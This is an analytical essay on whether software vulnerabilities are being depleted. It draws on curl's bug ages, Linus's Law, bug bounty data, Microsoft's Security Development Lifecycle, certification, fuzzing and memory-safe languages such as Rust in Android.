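Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used file-transfer program curl, suggested using the age of newly found vulnerabilities to tell whether a project is running out of them. If tools can find nearly all vulnerabilities, the old ones will soon be gone, and only those that programmers have just added will be left to find. The age of newly found vulnerabilities should then fall towards zero.

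In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) applied this test to curl in April 2026. The average and median ages had not started to fall, and neither had the number of bugs being fixed. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, though he warned that one project is weak evidence. Security reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. About 15% or 16% described a real vulnerability. The April release fixed eight vulnerabilities, bringing curl's total to 188, and Stenberg thought the project might publish close to 50 during the year.

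A simple model shows what the test can detect. Suppose that programmers add 100 vulnerabilities to a program each year and that people find and fix 22% of those present, roughly the rate in the open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. The number present settles at

100/0.22 ≈ 455,

because 22% of 455 is 100, so people remove as many as programmers add. Then new tools allow people to find 90% each year. In the table, a vulnerability's age is the number of calendar years since the year when programmers added it.

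| Year | Present | Found and fixed | Average age when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 455 | 100 | 3.5 years |
| First year with them | 455 | 409 | 3.5 years |
| Second year | 145 | 131 | 1.4 years |
| Third year | 115 | 103 | 0.3 years |
| Fourth year | 111 | 100 | 0.1 years |

In the first year, the number of discoveries quadruples but their average age stays the same, because the tools find both old and new vulnerabilities. The average age falls only once most of the old ones are gone. Curl's results in April 2026 are therefore what one would expect soon after a new method comes into use, even if the supply is about to run out. They would also fit a dense supply. If the program had 50,000 vulnerabilities and the tools found 409 of them, the first year would look much the same, but the second and third years would look like the first.

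The age of vulnerabilities can be more informative than their number. By the fourth year in the model, people are again finding 100 vulnerabilities a year, as they did before the new tools, but only about 11 remain at the end of each year instead of 355. A vendor that looked only at the yearly count might think nothing had improved.

Stenberg's version of the test would be slow to show a change, because it uses the average age of all the vulnerabilities found in curl. If the first 180 had an average age of seven years and the next eight were brand new, the average would fall only to 6.7. Plotting the ages of each year's discoveries separately would reveal a change sooner. The test also works only for programs that are still changing. If programmers stopped working on a program in 2010, any vulnerability found in 2026 is at least 16 years old, even if it is the last one.

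### Running out for one method

One search method can run out of vulnerabilities to find while another still finds many. For example, if a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer can find 100 of them, the fuzzer will find almost nothing after the vendor has fixed 95 of those, and a graph of its discoveries will level off. But 905 vulnerabilities would remain, and someone with a tool that can read and reason about code might find hundreds of them.

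Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, remembers a similar change when fuzzers became able to find vulnerabilities in almost any program that reads structured data. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that each such advance overturns what people believed about how many vulnerabilities existing software contains. Firefox fits this pattern, because Mozilla had fuzzed it for years and Mozilla's engineers said that AI found flaws that fuzzing often misses.

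The decline that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD may therefore have occurred because the flaws that the methods of 1998 to 2005 could find were running out. The rediscovery rate in RAND's data could be low for a similar reason, if BUSBY's methods found flaws that public researchers' methods did not.

Mozilla would reply that the succession of methods must end once tools can find everything an expert could. This is plausible for any fixed piece of code. But the Arizona State team more than tripled the number of flaws it found mostly by changing how it used its existing models, which suggests that tools able to find every type of flaw may still miss many individual ones.

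The code also keeps changing as programmers add features, and each fix may introduce a new fault. Stenberg reports that the fixes suggested by AI tools are sometimes incomplete or wrong. If one fix in ten added a vulnerability, Mozilla's 423 fixes in April would have added about 42. That would slow depletion without preventing it, because each round of fixes would still leave fewer vulnerabilities than the one before. New features could do more to maintain the supply, because programmers may add them faster as AI writes more code. Mozilla warned that such code might become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs might grow at least as fast as tools improve.

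A WeLiveSecurity writer hoped that discoveries would peak and then fall, once AI tools had worked through the old code and developers were using them to check new code before release. For that to happen, developers would have to search at least as well as attackers, and keep doing so as methods improve. If a vendor's testers stop finding vulnerabilities, it can reasonably conclude that their current methods have little left to find. Mozilla could have concluded this about its fuzzers in early 2026, when Firefox still had hundreds of vulnerabilities.

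## Whether more people looking means fewer flaws left

If one search method can run out of flaws while others still find them, a vendor might do best to attract many people who use different methods. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote the best-known version of this idea in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who in the early 1990s sometimes released new versions to his volunteers more than once a day.

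Raymond argues that each new user puts different demands on a program, and each volunteer programmer brings different tools and habits, so a bug that is hard for most people may be easy for one of them. Volunteers also select themselves, and those who send in a fix have usually learned how the program works. Finally, people can hunt for bugs without much coordination, so adding more people causes few of the management problems of a larger programming team.

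People use the slogan for three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: with enough searchers, someone soon finds almost every flaw | More searchers find more flaws in the same code, until few remain | Flaws survive years of skilled searching |
| Fixing: once someone finds a flaw, the fix is obvious to someone | Correct patches soon follow reports | Patches are slow or faulty |
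| Openness: open code is safer than closed code | Open programs have fewer serious flaws than closed ones that people search equally hard | There is no difference, or open programs have more |

Raymond's longer version of Linus's Law covers only finding and fixing bugs. A paper commissioned by Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, went further and claimed that the security benefits of open source "stem directly from its openness", as quoted in Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*.

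Torvalds thought that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Data from browsers support him. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) found that developers took an average of 81 days to fix a reported vulnerability in stable releases of Chromium, and 74 days in Firefox. In the study of open-source lifetimes, vulnerabilities in the two browsers lasted an average of 2.1 and 3.7 years respectively. The samples differ, but a flaw seems to go unreported for about 90% of its life in Chromium and 95% in Firefox.

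Raymond's main evidence that people find nearly every problem quickly was that Linux worked. He argued that if the law were false, such a complex system should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is a poor test for vulnerabilities, because a flaw like Heartbleed does not disturb a system in normal use. Vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel lasted 4.7 years on average, which is hard to reconcile with Raymond's claim.

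### Why opening a system might help both sides equally

Opponents of open source argue that published code also helps attackers. Anderson argued in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument uses the law that a large system's failure rate after t hours of testing is about k/t. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing are then worth only t/λ, so they leave more flaws behind. Someone who could read the code would find those flaws at the rate

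k/(t/λ) = λk/t.

But the attackers can't read the code either, so they work λ times more slowly and find flaws at the rate

(1/λ) × λk/t = k/t.

This is the rate they would have faced if everyone could read the code.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which k is about 43, with 1,000 hours of testing and λ set at 5. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.

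| Who can read the code | Average time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 23 hours |
| Both sides | 23 hours |
| Defenders only | 116 hours |
| Attackers only | 5 hours |

A vendor of closed software may object that its own staff can read the code, so the 116-hour figure applies to it. Anderson answered that outside testers, who can't read the code, soon do most of the testing. Even if λ were 100, 50 insiders would achieve only as much as 5,000 outsiders, and a large product might have 20,000 outsiders testing it. This answer is weaker for security than for reliability, because most outside testers just use the program, and ordinary use would never have exposed Heartbleed. A vendor whose staff search their own code well may therefore gain something by keeping it closed.

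Easy decompilation, which reconstructs readable source code from a finished program, would reduce that gain. Anderson noted in 2002 that outsiders could already inspect closed programs in part. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. If attackers can do this to the program in the table, the time they need falls from 116 hours towards 23. Independent researchers can use the same tools, but Anderson pointed out that laws against reporting defects can keep a system closed even when outsiders have the technology to inspect it.

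The cancellation occurs only if there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent, people find them at random, and the vendor fixes each one immediately. None of these conditions holds exactly. IBM, for instance, fixed a mainframe bug on average only the eighth time someone reported it. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly check whether it works on Linux by reading the code, but may need much longer to test it on Windows. The effect of openness then depends on whether defenders can patch during that time. Anderson offered the result as a way to identify which differences between open and closed systems matter, not as a conclusion that the two are equally secure in practice.

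### Comparisons of open and closed programs

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open and nine closed packages, chosen so that most had a rival of the other type, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. The typical open package had less severe vulnerabilities, with a median score of 5.7 out of 10 against 6.8 for closed packages, and its developers had left 17.6% of published vulnerabilities unpatched, against 30.4%. But the difference in severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and patching varied greatly between vendors and even within one. Microsoft had left 4% of the vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7.

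Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. But he studied only 17 packages, so he could easily have missed a real advantage for open code. His results neither establish nor refute the openness claim.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret. In the early 2000s, people reported about 50 a year in both Windows and Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. Anderson expected the extra use to make Windows more reliable by the same factor. Since it clearly was not, he inferred that Linux had better code or more effective testers.

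Equal counts do not support that inference. Under the k/t law, the number of flaws people find in a year is the failure rate per hour multiplied by the hours of use that year. If Windows had always had 20 times as many users as an equally well-written program, its failure rate would be a twentieth as high, but people would use it for 20 times as many hours, so they would find the same number of flaws in each program every year. More people looking can therefore leave fewer flaws without changing the yearly number of reports.

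### Linux files that many developers changed

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's Law on one open-source system, the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel. They used the project's records to see who had changed each file, and compared this with the file's known vulnerabilities. If having more people look at code leaves fewer flaws, the files with the most developers should have been the safest. The rival hypothesis was that having too many developers work on a file makes it less secure.

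Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues report in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* that files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability. Files that separate groups of developers had worked on were also more likely to have one than files whose developers collaborated.

These results don't show that an extra developer makes a file less secure. Large and complicated files probably need more developers and contain more mistakes. Important files may also attract more researchers, and so have more *known* vulnerabilities. But the study shows that the number of contributors is a bad measure of scrutiny. Someone who changes a file may read only the part they need, and every change can add a fault. Raymond's law is more plausible for people who test or review code than for people who write it.

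### What bug bounties show about extra searchers

Bug bounties offer a more direct test, because the people who take part are looking for vulnerabilities. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. The number of bugs found in a programme was roughly proportional to

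h^1.10,

where h is the number of researchers taking part. A programme with twice as many researchers would have about 2.1 times as many discoveries.

Each researcher's returns fell quickly. By the fitted curve, researchers found a tenth bug in a programme about a seventieth as often as a first. Total rewards grew with each discovery, but too slowly to make up for the falling odds. Across all programmes, a tenth bug was about an eleventh as common as a first, so researchers did better by moving between programmes than by staying in one. Maillart and colleagues saw this as support for Brady, Anderson and Ball's theory that each tester uses a program in a distinct way. They advised organisations to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who had already done well.

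The exponent of 1.10 is probably weaker evidence about the effect of extra searchers than it seems. The data cover only rewards that programmes paid, so they appear to leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs must rise with the number of people. Programmes with many easy flaws would also attract more researchers. There is much stronger evidence that most individuals soon stop finding flaws in a given programme, while newcomers still find some.

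The rate of discovery nevertheless falls over time. In the 35 programmes, it fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so a programme that had run ten times as long received bugs at about 40% of the earlier rate. Zhao and colleagues (2015) earlier found a decline in many programmes on HackerOne and on Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. A lack of people did not cause that decline, since Grossklags described both platforms' communities as large and continuously growing in a 2016 talk on the research, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*

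The decline could mean that programmes were running out of easy flaws or that researchers had gone elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues found that each newly launched programme was associated with one or two fewer reports a month for existing ones. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found no significant such effect in a larger set of HackerOne data, although older programmes still received fewer valid reports. They suggested that the earlier result might have the causation backwards, because companies may start programmes when they see others receiving many reports. But that would make new programmes coincide with more reports, which would hide a loss of researchers rather than mimic one. A better explanation may be that their data included private programmes, which invite selected researchers and keep them for longer. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing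 that old programmes don't lose out to new ones.

Atefi and colleagues studied 25,358 security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, and found that outsiders and the vendors' own staff reported significantly different types of flaws, in different parts of the code. This suggests that a bounty adds to the staff's work rather than only duplicating it. In Chromium, staff most often reported access beyond the limits of a block of memory, as in Heartbleed, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released.

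In the same data, earlier searching appears to make later searching harder. Chromium's stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, had 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and their flaws stayed unpatched 6.5 times as long after the first report. If flaws in both had been equally easy to find, people should have rediscovered those in stable releases far more often, but the rediscovery rate was only about twice as high, 8.6% against 4.3%. Atefi and colleagues inferred that developers and early testers had already removed many of the easy flaws. Firefox's stable releases had more reporters than its development releases but a lower rediscovery rate, 9.3% against 12.4%.

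### Heartbleed and the weaknesses in cryptography

Heartbleed is the standard counterexample to Raymond's claim. Anyone could read the code, and the flaw affected about 18% of websites that used encryption (*Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*), yet it went unnoticed for about two years (*Are All Bugs Shallow?*). Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, defended the claim in 2015 by saying of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015).

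Zemlin's defence is plausible for Heartbleed. Millions of people used OpenSSL, but few read the code. When two teams did look, they found the bug independently within days of each other. Heartbleed therefore refutes the idea that people will read code because they can, but not the idea that enough readers would find its flaws. But if supporters apply the defence to every flaw that stays hidden, no hidden flaw could count against their claim. A fair test of whether enough readers find flaws needs something that many skilled people are known to have studied.

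Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that an opponent knows how a system works and lacks only the key, so they publish their algorithms and invite others to attack them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

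In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much study the algorithms had received or whether both companies had found the same weaknesses. But widely used cryptography has usually had years of expert attention. If these algorithms had, too few people looking is a poor explanation for why the weaknesses remained, and a new kind of searcher found what many skilled people had missed. That would count against the finding claim if "eyeballs" means more people of the same sort. It would fit Raymond's explanation, in which flaws are found mainly because the searchers are varied.

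The announcement also shows a limit to the fixing claim. The remedy is obvious, because newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect already exist. But OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check, and that kind of patch cannot repair a weak algorithm. Everyone who relies on the algorithm must switch to another, and the two companies did not plan to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027.

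Even confirming a flaw can require experts. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack only makes a search faster, so it is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help confirm such a result, but an expert may still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

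### When false reports overwhelmed curl

More people sent reports to the file-transfer program curl, but the number of people who could check them stayed the same. During 2025 and early 2026, its bug bounty received so many worthless AI-written reports that Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues closed it on 1 February 2026. In March the project went back to taking reports through HackerOne because it had found GitHub inadequate for handling them.

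Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports later stopped being a problem, even though nearly every report still involved AI. The share that described a real vulnerability was back to at least its 2024 level, and many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Better AI models are probably part of the reason, but closing the bounty may also have driven away people who sent careless reports in the hope of payment. Curl's experience alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

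Suppose a project's maintainers can check 20 reports a week. If 15% are real, the maintainers confirm three vulnerabilities. If a flood of bad reports lowers the share to 5%, they confirm one, and the other real reports wait in the queue. More people have sent reports, but the maintainers fix fewer flaws. Raymond assumed that contributors have first learned how the program works. That was reasonable when writing a convincing report took knowledge and effort, but AI made it possible to write one without either.

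Stenberg also noticed that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports that people would not have written independently. A hundred people who give the same instructions to the same model may search little more widely than one person. By Raymond's reasoning, they would count as few extra reviewers because they add little variety.

### People who can look and people who do

As Anderson put it, the safety of software depends on the scrutiny it actually gets rather than what it might get in theory. Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. He doubted they would ever study Linux's smart card drivers as closely as a hostile government might.

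Records of who reports vulnerabilities support this. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues identified 2,193 people and organisations that had reported 4,756 CVEs in Linux, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's products. About 20% of them had made 80% of the reports, and these productive reporters specialised in particular projects and types of flaw. The projects also relied on a changing crowd of people who each found a flaw or two, and first-time reporters contributed a significant share of the reports each year. Both groups are tiny compared with the number of people who use the software.

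Money is only one reason people look for flaws. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% rise in bounties brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports, and concluded that researchers care largely about other things. Curiosity, reputation and irritation can all be powerful motives. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

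People can also suddenly gain a reason to look for flaws. For about 20 years, banks had used special processors to protect cash card PINs, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks was not evidence that the processors were secure.

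Attackers may also have reasons to look where helpful outsiders do not. Atefi and colleagues found that the flaws attackers had exploited in Firefox were most often in the XPConnect component, which outsiders rarely mentioned in their reports. They could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern. But it shows how a bounty program can receive hundreds of good reports and still miss the flaws that attackers want.

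For deliberate attacks, then, the number of users is a poor measure of the larger and more varied search that premise 3 describes. A product with a million users can get more scrutiny than one with a hundred million if it attracts more people with the skill and motive to break it.

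## What security work before release achieves

Before release, a vendor can search a program for flaws and build it so that some kinds of flaw cannot occur. If this work is effective, vendors that do more of it should have fewer vulnerabilities to fix after release. This is hard to check, because the number of published vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look as well as how many exist.

### Why published counts mislead

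Popular products attract more researchers and attackers, so people find more of their flaws. A vendor that invests in security before release also tends to keep looking for flaws afterwards, pay bounties and publish what it learns. The table shows a hypothetical vendor whose investment halves the number of flaws in its next version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities at release | 200 | 100 |
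| Share that people find in the first year | 20% | 60% |
| Published in the first year | 40 | 60 |
| Still hidden after a year | 160 | 40 |

The number of published vulnerabilities rises by half, even though the new version has only a quarter as many hidden vulnerabilities after a year. A customer who chose the version with fewer published vulnerabilities would get the less secure product.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that let about 50 organisations search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release. The increase in patches presumably came from better searching rather than from worse products.

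Thorough testing can leave little public record of the vulnerabilities it finds. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 bugs that Google's free fuzzing service had found in 316 open-source projects. Developers often fixed the bugs quickly, but few of the vulnerabilities among them received CVE entries.

The best way to avoid these problems is to search two products equally hard with the same methods and compare the results, but few studies have done this. Anyone relying on public counts has to ask whether a change in search effort or methods could explain the difference, and whether that change would raise or lower the counts.

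### Microsoft's before-and-after figures

Microsoft made the best-known attempt to show that security work before release is worthwhile. In early 2002 it began a series of "security pushes", in which whole product teams trained in security, reviewed code and tested for vulnerabilities. It later turned these into a required process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how developers first list what an attacker might want and how they could reach it (threat modelling). They then scan the code with automated tools, review it by hand and fuzz it, which means testing it with malformed input. Finally, a separate team decides whether the product is ready to ship.

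Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of this process. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives the number of security bulletins for it and for Windows 2000. Microsoft published a longer comparison of vulnerabilities. Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* compares Vista with Windows XP, which predated the process.

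| What Microsoft counted | Before the lifecycle | With the lifecycle | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletins, Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years, Server 2003 and its predecessor | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| Vulnerabilities in the first year, XP and Vista | 122 | 66 | 46% |

These figures are inexact. Computerworld's *Microsoft*, reporting on the same study of Vista, gives 129 for XP instead of 122. Both counts exceed the 88 that Alhazmi and Malaiya found over more than three years, and both are far below XP's eventual total. If the lifecycle mainly removed flaws that were easy to find, it would reduce early counts more than later ones.

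More people seem to have been looking for vulnerabilities in Windows in 2007 than in 2002, which probably raised Vista's count rather than lowering it. But other changes could have lowered the counts. Microsoft turned off more features by default in Server 2003. In two years, that version's web server needed one bulletin, for a component that was not installed by default. Turning features off protects customers, but it doesn't mean the code contained fewer mistakes.

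Lipner and Howard also compared the security bulletins for SQL Server, Microsoft's database, in the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security push, and found fewer after it. Some of that drop could have come from outsiders finding flaws in the first period that Microsoft then fixed, which left fewer to find. Oracle's competing database is a rough control. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes David Litchfield, an outside researcher, who credited the lifecycle for SQL Server's low number of flaws since 2002 and thought Oracle was still repeating basic mistakes. However, researchers may have searched Oracle's database harder.

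Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to make conclusive claims, and some people still had doubts years later. On a mailing list in 2011, one participant argued that neither the number nor the types of Microsoft's vulnerabilities had changed much. Christey (2011), of the research organisation MITRE, replied that the types had changed, but that Microsoft's advisories obscured this by using vague terms such as "memory corruption" for flaws that differed from the earlier ones. Tests by the researcher Dan Kaminsky, cited in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, provide better evidence. Kaminsky fuzzed successive versions of Microsoft's software and found fewer flaws in the later ones, a result that doesn't depend on how many other people were looking for flaws.

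The lifecycle probably reduced the number of vulnerabilities substantially, though nobody can say by how much or which part of the process was responsible. The evidence also supports premise 1, that vendors searched hard before release. Microsoft documented an unusually large effort on Server 2003, and people still found 49 vulnerabilities in it within two and a half years.

### Whether certified products have fewer vulnerabilities

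Some customers rely on an outside laboratory to check a vendor's work. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, the vendor describes the security features its product is meant to have, and an accredited laboratory tests whether it has them. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many governments require a certificate before buying a product.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched 5,356 current and expired certificates to the National Vulnerability Database. They found vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, and 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after certification. Buffer overflows were the most common type, and the mix of types resembled that in open-source software.

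They then tested whether products that had gone through stricter evaluation did better. A product's assurance level, which reflects how strict the evaluation was, had almost no rank correlation with its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). The correlation with the vulnerabilities' average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe flaws. The results were similar for how thoroughly the laboratory had searched for vulnerabilities, at −0.08 for number and −0.34 for severity.

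The weak relationship between stricter certification and the number of vulnerabilities may partly arise because products that need strict evaluation also attract more skilled attackers. The relationship with severity may reflect differences between kinds of product. Different kinds seek different certification levels, and a flaw in a specialised device may score lower than one in an operating system, however strictly each was evaluated. Janovsky and colleagues left out smart cards, many of which have high assurance levels, because that industry rarely reports vulnerabilities through the CVE list. They also had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so they could compare only stricter with less strict certification.

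Certificates also cover less than many buyers probably assume. Patel (2026), drawing on experience in a testing laboratory, explains in *SoK* that a certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. The vendor decides what the laboratory examines. Janovsky and colleagues found a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect to its local network. A later attack through that network would not make the certificate wrong, because the laboratory never tested for one. Vendors also choose and pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient.

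A laboratory can follow the evaluation rules and still miss a serious weakness. One certified device for entering card PINs failed when attackers cut a small hole in its case and attached a paperclip to an internal wire. Evaluations do catch mistakes, though. Patel describes how a tester may find only nine of the twelve encryption methods listed in a product's documents, or find that the product accepts an invalid certificate it is documented to reject. These checks test whether a product meets its stated requirements, which is narrower than testing whether someone can break it.

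### Finding flaws one at a time

Code review, penetration testing and fuzzing find individual flaws, which programmers then fix. Researchers can measure how many flaws reviewers miss by giving them code with known flaws. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

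How much additional reviewers help depends on whether they miss the same flaws. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding any given flaw, three reviewers together will miss one flaw in eight on average. If half of the flaws are obvious to every reviewer and nobody notices the rest, three reviewers will miss half of the flaws, the same as one reviewer would.

In a penetration test, specialists attack a nearly finished product. Lipner and Howard considered this a poor way to find and remove flaws, since threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing were more thorough. At Microsoft, the final penetration test mainly checked the earlier work. If it found many flaws, the team was supposed to repeat the earlier steps instead of fixing only those flaws and releasing the product.

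Fuzzing has the largest public record. Google launched its fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, in December 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that within five months the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. By November 2024 it had helped projects fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. Many were in code that people already used, but the service also tests new code as programmers write it, so it catches some flaws before release.

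Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz found more than 425 security problems in these two image-processing programs, which people had already fuzzed and audited widely. One researcher had thought ImageMagick had no flaws left that were easy to find by fuzzing, but OSS-Fuzz began finding security problems within hours of adding each program.

Later searches found flaws that OSS-Fuzz had missed. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 vulnerabilities that one of its researchers found in December 2024 in GStreamer, a library for playing audio and video. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but its tests reached only about 19% of the code. Its tests reached about 60% of the code in Poppler, a PDF library. A Linux document viewer that uses Poppler also relied on a library for an older document format. OSS-Fuzz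 did not test that library, which contained a critical vulnerability.

In these cases, more careful use of the same method might have found the flaws. A fuzzer can also run the faulty line many times without triggering the fault. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a web server function 1,910 times without a failure, although the function divides by zero and crashes if a user-supplied number is exactly 4,312. If that number were equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, 1,910 runs would have had only about a 3% chance of finding the bug. Other flaws appear only with inputs larger than two gigabytes or after hours of running time, but fuzzers usually run each input for a fraction of a second.

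AI has added new ways to search the same projects for flaws. In 2024 Google used language models to write fuzzing programs for code that its existing tests did not reach. These programs found 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that was probably two decades old. Google said the existing human-written tests could not have found that one (The Hacker News, 2024). In 2026 Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Most of those crashes may not be exploitable, but the ten takeovers show that years of fuzzing had missed serious flaws.

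The fuzzing still helped remove 11,000 vulnerabilities, many of which attackers could otherwise have found with free tools and used. However, a vendor that keeps fuzzing will need exponentially more computing power for each new discovery.

### Making a class of flaw impossible

A vendor can also change how it writes programs so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur, or can occur only in a few places. Programs written in C and C++ can contain memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as Heartbleed. Rust, a newer language, normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of a block of memory, so a programmer who forgets to check a length can still cause a crash but won't expose the data beyond the block.

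Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, 76% of its total (The Hacker News, 2025). Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 up to September, and put their share at 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

The absolute numbers are better evidence than the share, which could fall simply because other kinds of vulnerability increased. If the 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 others. If 36 is 24% of the total for 2024, there were about 114 others. The total therefore fell by about half, from roughly 293 to 150, even though the other kinds increased. Memory-safe languages do little to prevent other mistakes, such as giving an app the wrong permissions.

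Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that the number fell so far. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new code. If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of L years and follow an exponential distribution, code that is a years old should have

e^(a/L)

times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. For five-year-old code, this gives 3.4 with the average lifetime of 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in open-source projects, and 7.4 with the 2.5 years that Google observed in its own. When programmers stop adding unsafe code, the remaining flaws in the old code should decline exponentially.

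Google's word for this, "decay", can mislead, because flaws in aging code disappear only when people find and fix them. Google's strategy therefore still depends on reviewers and fuzzers to clean up the old code. The formula is also based on flaws found by the time of the studies. If better tools reveal many more old flaws, as they did in Firefox in 2026, old code contains more than the formula suggests.

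Vander Stoep reported that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, which had about 5 million lines, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Google (2022) had earlier given a similar figure for many of its older components.

One discovery is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, but neither problem could plausibly account for the whole difference between the Rust code and the older code. If the expected number of discoveries were 4.7, there would still be a 5% chance of finding one or none, so the data are compatible with a rate of almost one per million lines. If people had found only a tenth of the flaws in the Rust code, it would have two per million lines, 500 times fewer than the older code.

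Rust does not prevent every kind of error. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs relatively often in Rust projects. Few of these bugs were vulnerabilities, but those few tended to be more critical. The frequent detection and the small share of vulnerabilities may be partly because Rust turns many memory errors into crashes, which a fuzzer can easily detect and an attacker can do less with.

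Mathematical proof can rule out more kinds of error. An experiment tested this on compilers by searching for bugs in proved and unproved code with the same method. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions that a computer can run. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

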